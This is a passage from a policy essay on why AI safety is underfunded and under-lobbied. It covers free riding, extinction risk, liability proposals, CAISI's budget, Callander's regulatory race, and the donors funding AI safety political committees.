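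People with little at stake should behave differently from people with little influence. Someone who loses $10 has no reason to think about it again. Someone who believes they have a 1% chance of being killed may leave the lobbying to others, but should still want to protect themselves. A family cannot free ride on a neighbour's locked fallout shelter, yet relatively few Americans built shelters even in the early 1960s, when fear of nuclear war was intense. This is only modest evidence that people can neglect a large danger even when they cannot rely on others for protection, because shelters were expensive and many people doubted that they would work.

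Pollution victims differ because they tend to live near one another and near the source. They can see or smell the damage, and a few dozen of them can fill a council meeting. People who live beside a planned data centre are in the same position. In November 2026, voters in 43 cities approved restrictions on data centres, but no comparable local movement demanded that anyone test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons.

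Free riding predicts this difference because neighbours form a small group with a large shared loss. Disbelief also predicts it, because a row of diesel generators is easier to believe in than an engineered virus. The difference therefore does not show which explanation is right.

### Owners who share the danger

Unlike a factory owner, who can live upwind of the factory, AI executives and lobbyists could not escape human extinction. The industry's owners therefore have some personal interest in preventing it, though that interest may be tiny compared with what they could earn.

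Suppose that delaying a new model for a year would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A chief executive who valued their own life at $1 billion, about a hundred times the figure governments usually use, would value that reduction in risk at $1 million. If the delay reduced the value of their shares by $100 million, a selfish executive would release the model on time. They would have even less reason to wait if a rival were about to release a similar model, because the delay would then reduce the risk by less.

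Lipsitch (2016) argues that people can have rational incentives to treat unpredictable risks as smaller than they are, and discusses competition and limited liability in this context. Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm their company does. Lipsitch suggests compulsory liability insurance as one possible remedy, because insurers would charge more for more dangerous activities. But no insurer could pay out after a global catastrophe, so premiums would reflect only smaller accidents.

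Sharing the danger has more effect on people who care about others. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* names two Anthropic employees among the donors to political committees that support stricter AI rules. One of them, Jan Leike, leads research there on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Their donations would be hard to explain if everyone who earned a living from AI belonged to a single interest group.

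### Nobody left to organise

People who fail to organise before a disaster often organise afterwards. Thalidomide injured thousands of babies around 1960, mostly outside the United States, and public alarm helped to pass a 1962 US law that required drugmakers to prove that new medicines worked. This could not happen after extinction, because no one would be left to protest or pass a law.

The law professor Jonathan Wiener bases a separate theory on this difference. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* summarises a lecture in which he contrasted rare catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each has a reason to overuse it. A fishing village can see its catch fall and agree on limits before the fish are gone, but people facing a rare global catastrophe may get no such warning. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that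 this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is.

Smaller disasters do leave people who can complain. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that because nobody can hold a developer liable after an uninsurable catastrophe, the law should make developers liable for creating the risk of one. Courts could do this by adding damages for that risk when an AI system causes a smaller harm of a similar kind. For example, if a system helped a criminal release a mild pathogen that made 500 people ill, the victims could also collect damages for the risk of something much worse. This would give them a private incentive to bring a case that protected everyone. The proposal would fail if no smaller accident came before the catastrophe.

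### Other explanations

Several other theories could account for small safety budgets, and each makes a prediction that free riding does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People do not believe in the danger | Prevention budgets rise after a disaster | COVID-19 led to very little new money for prevention |
| People doubt that the money would help | Advocates ask for powers and rules before money | This fits AI well |
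| Private donors already pay | Private spending is large where public spending is small | This fits AI research, but not vaccines |
| Companies and countries are racing | Companies resist rules that slow them down, but not public testing budgets | This fits much of the AI industry |
| The industry gains power before the government learns what to do | Rules become harder to pass as the industry grows | Too early to tell: most of the candidates that Leading the Future backed won in 2026, but many had safe seats |

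Wiener attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes partly to psychology. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they become numb when the number of possible victims is very large. He therefore expects experts to worry about such risks more than the public does. But experts seem less worried than the public about AI in general. In surveys Pew published in 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a good effect on the country over the next 20 years.

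Many Americans also want the government to do more. Pew found that 58% of adults feared it would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC survey in which 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% wanted development to continue. Some of these people were probably thinking about jobs or electricity bills, so they may still doubt that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Disbelief explains pandemic budgets much less well, because hardly anyone in 2021 doubted that pandemics happen, though many may have assumed the next one was decades away.

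Doubt about what money would buy seems to explain more of CAISI's small budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre has strong technical staff but little influence, because neither developers nor the rest of the federal government are required to act on its findings. It had only a peripheral role when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. In April 2026 the White House removed the researcher chosen to lead the centre, who had been in the job for four days. An advocate could reasonably conclude that Congress should give the centre legal powers before increasing its budget tenfold.

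Britain's experience is evidence that money helps even without such powers. Its institute cannot regulate developers either, but documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about recent models list several weaknesses that it found and none that CAISI found. The British institute also has closer links to the prime minister and the intelligence services, so its larger budget may be only part of the reason for the difference.

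Donors' ability to fund work themselves could explain why they rarely lobby for public money. A foundation can pay for research but cannot pass a law, so it makes sense for donors to fund research and lobby for rules. Ball expects philanthropists to pay generously for private oversight of AI even if Congress does not pay for a public body. But lobbying can bring in more money than giving directly. Suppose a donor could spend $1 million on a direct grant or on a campaign to raise CAISI's budget by $90 million. If the campaign raised the chance of that increase by just over one percentage point, it would on average bring more money into safety work than the grant, even if the increase lasted only a year. A donor who still prefers the grant must think the campaign would have less effect than that, or that the government would spend the money less usefully.

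Competition explains resistance to rules better than it explains small budgets, because a developer can lose customers while it waits for a review but loses nothing when taxpayers fund more reviewers. Rivalry between countries can even help a safety budget. The White House, for example, justified its funding request for CAISI mainly by appealing to American technological dominance. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable, so governments that want safer systems may hesitate to share it with rivals.

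Shulman and Thornley compare the problem to climate change, which scholars usually model as free riding between countries. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) reviewed the evidence for that model and found it weak. They think climate politics is mostly a conflict over who gains and who loses. Disputes over AI rules look similar, since developers would bear the delays. The testing budget looks different, because hardly anyone would notice losing the money.

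### Callander's race

In *Regulating AI* (2025), the Stanford political economist Steven Callander describes a timing problem in which the government cannot know which rules are best until people have used a new technology widely enough to reveal its harms. But wider use also makes the industry richer and more powerful, so by the time officials know what to do, the industry may be able to stop them.

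Suppose officials need five years to learn how to regulate a technology, but its developers need only four to become strong enough to block a law. If officials wait for better evidence, there will be no law, but if they act at once, they may pass a bad one. Callander adds that developers may know more about the dangers than officials do, and cites his own work with another economist showing that competition makes it harder to get developers to reveal what they know.

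Callander argues that an industry's political power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has and where its supporters live. The AI industry has plenty of money but lacks public sympathy. The Los Angeles Times reported that Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI. Data centres give the industry a presence in many districts, but they also create local opponents. So far, public hostility has probably done more to keep the race open than anything the government has learned.

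Callander's argument gives the government a reason to fund testing early, since a good testing office would help it learn about harms before they become widespread. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported more money for federal AI testing, although the argument might lead one to expect developers to oppose a larger CAISI. They may sincerely want the testing, or may prefer a tester with no power over them to a regulator.

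He also worries that politics could keep the technology itself from changing. The first companies to succeed can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Later companies may then copy those methods, even if a different approach would have been better or safer.

Callander proposes giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes too strong. He suggests that finance might look different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. The bureau's history only partly supports this idea. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual spending bills, but in 2025 the Trump administration halted much of its work and Congress cut the limit on its funding nearly in half. Callander also proposes keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular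 products, so that no company has every source of political power.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some critics think safety advocates have too much influence rather than too little. The economist Bruce Yandle named one version of this charge after Baptists who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and bootleggers who profited from the ban. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers.

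This charge can be true even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would close. The large company would gain from the law even if all its supporters, including the company's own chief executive, acted out of fear for humanity. People who might have founded such start-ups or bought from them cannot easily object, because most will never know what they lost. They are a diffuse interest too, and R Street describes entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market as a "latent" group in Olson's sense.

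R Street argues that established developers have good reason to want such protection. Five or six companies have each held the lead at some point, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action also fits the theory, though it is equally consistent with a sincere belief in stricter rules.

Evidence from people who study AI policy mostly points the other way. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024. Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture, defined as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, would lead to weak rules or none. Experts raised the possibility that companies would use AI policy to hold back competitors in only three interviews, and one of those experts said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training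 a model costs a billion dollars. Ball, who is sceptical of a central AI regulator, likewise thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

The interviews took place before Anthropic began funding political campaigns, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. One expert did suggest that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. But the industry is divided. If strict rules clearly favoured the leading developers, OpenAI's president would have less reason to fund the campaign against such rules.

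The charge is also much weaker against safety spending. Taxpayers pay for CAISI, so a bigger budget does not raise a start-up's costs. Concern about capture can be a reason to spend more public money. In 10 of the 17 interviews, experts described industry influence over academic research, which arises partly because universities depend on companies for money and computing power. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend independent funding for AI research and more technical expertise in government.

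### Whom the donors represent

A few rich people have far more say over AI policy than other citizens. Transformer reported in April 2026 that only six people had openly given to Public First's political committees. The largest gift was $500,000, from an AI policy researcher at Berkeley. At least another $5.5 million came through Public First Action from donors whose names are not public. The industry also has few donors, and Elon Musk spent $445 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit, far more than either network, so other rich people have even more influence.

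There may soon be many more such donors. Leicht expects employees of leading AI developers to become very rich as their companies go public. He wants them to fund a wider range of groups, partly so that Washington organisations represent "donor and expert beliefs with far greater fidelity". He anticipates that readers will find this "undemocratic, technocratic, elitist", and replies that the money will come anyway and will do less damage if it is spread across more organisations. That is a sensible reason to spread the money, but it does not mean the donors represent anyone else.

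The donors agree with much of the public that AI needs stricter rules, but their campaigns are weak evidence that voters share their reasons. According to Leicht, ARI's advertisements against Trahan attacked the draft bill's limits on state laws and did not mention what the bill would do for safety. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Voters persuaded by these advertisements have not endorsed the donors' views on human extinction, just as voters who like Leading the Future's message on immigration have not endorsed light regulation of AI.

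Donors who care deeply about future generations could still disagree about how to protect them, and pay lobbyists to argue against one another. Some of the donors Leicht describes want developers to keep their most powerful models largely for internal use, others think it safer to release them step by step in public view, and still others want the government to take over the companies.

Many of these donors also own shares in the companies they want regulated. When Anthropic employees support stricter rules, they may be giving up future profits or helping an employer that can afford to comply, and it is impossible to tell which from the donation alone. Most are probably acting on their moral beliefs, as patrons of citizen groups often have.

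Shulman and Thornley hope that people who care about the distant future will solve the collective action problem by doing work that benefits everyone. They recognise that the public may fear what such people would do with "imperfectly accountable power". Partly for that reason, they want these people to commit to requesting only policies that living citizens would be willing to pay for. Nobody could enforce that promise, but a legislator could check a request for $100 million against what living citizens would pay for, though not against what people in 2150 would have wanted.
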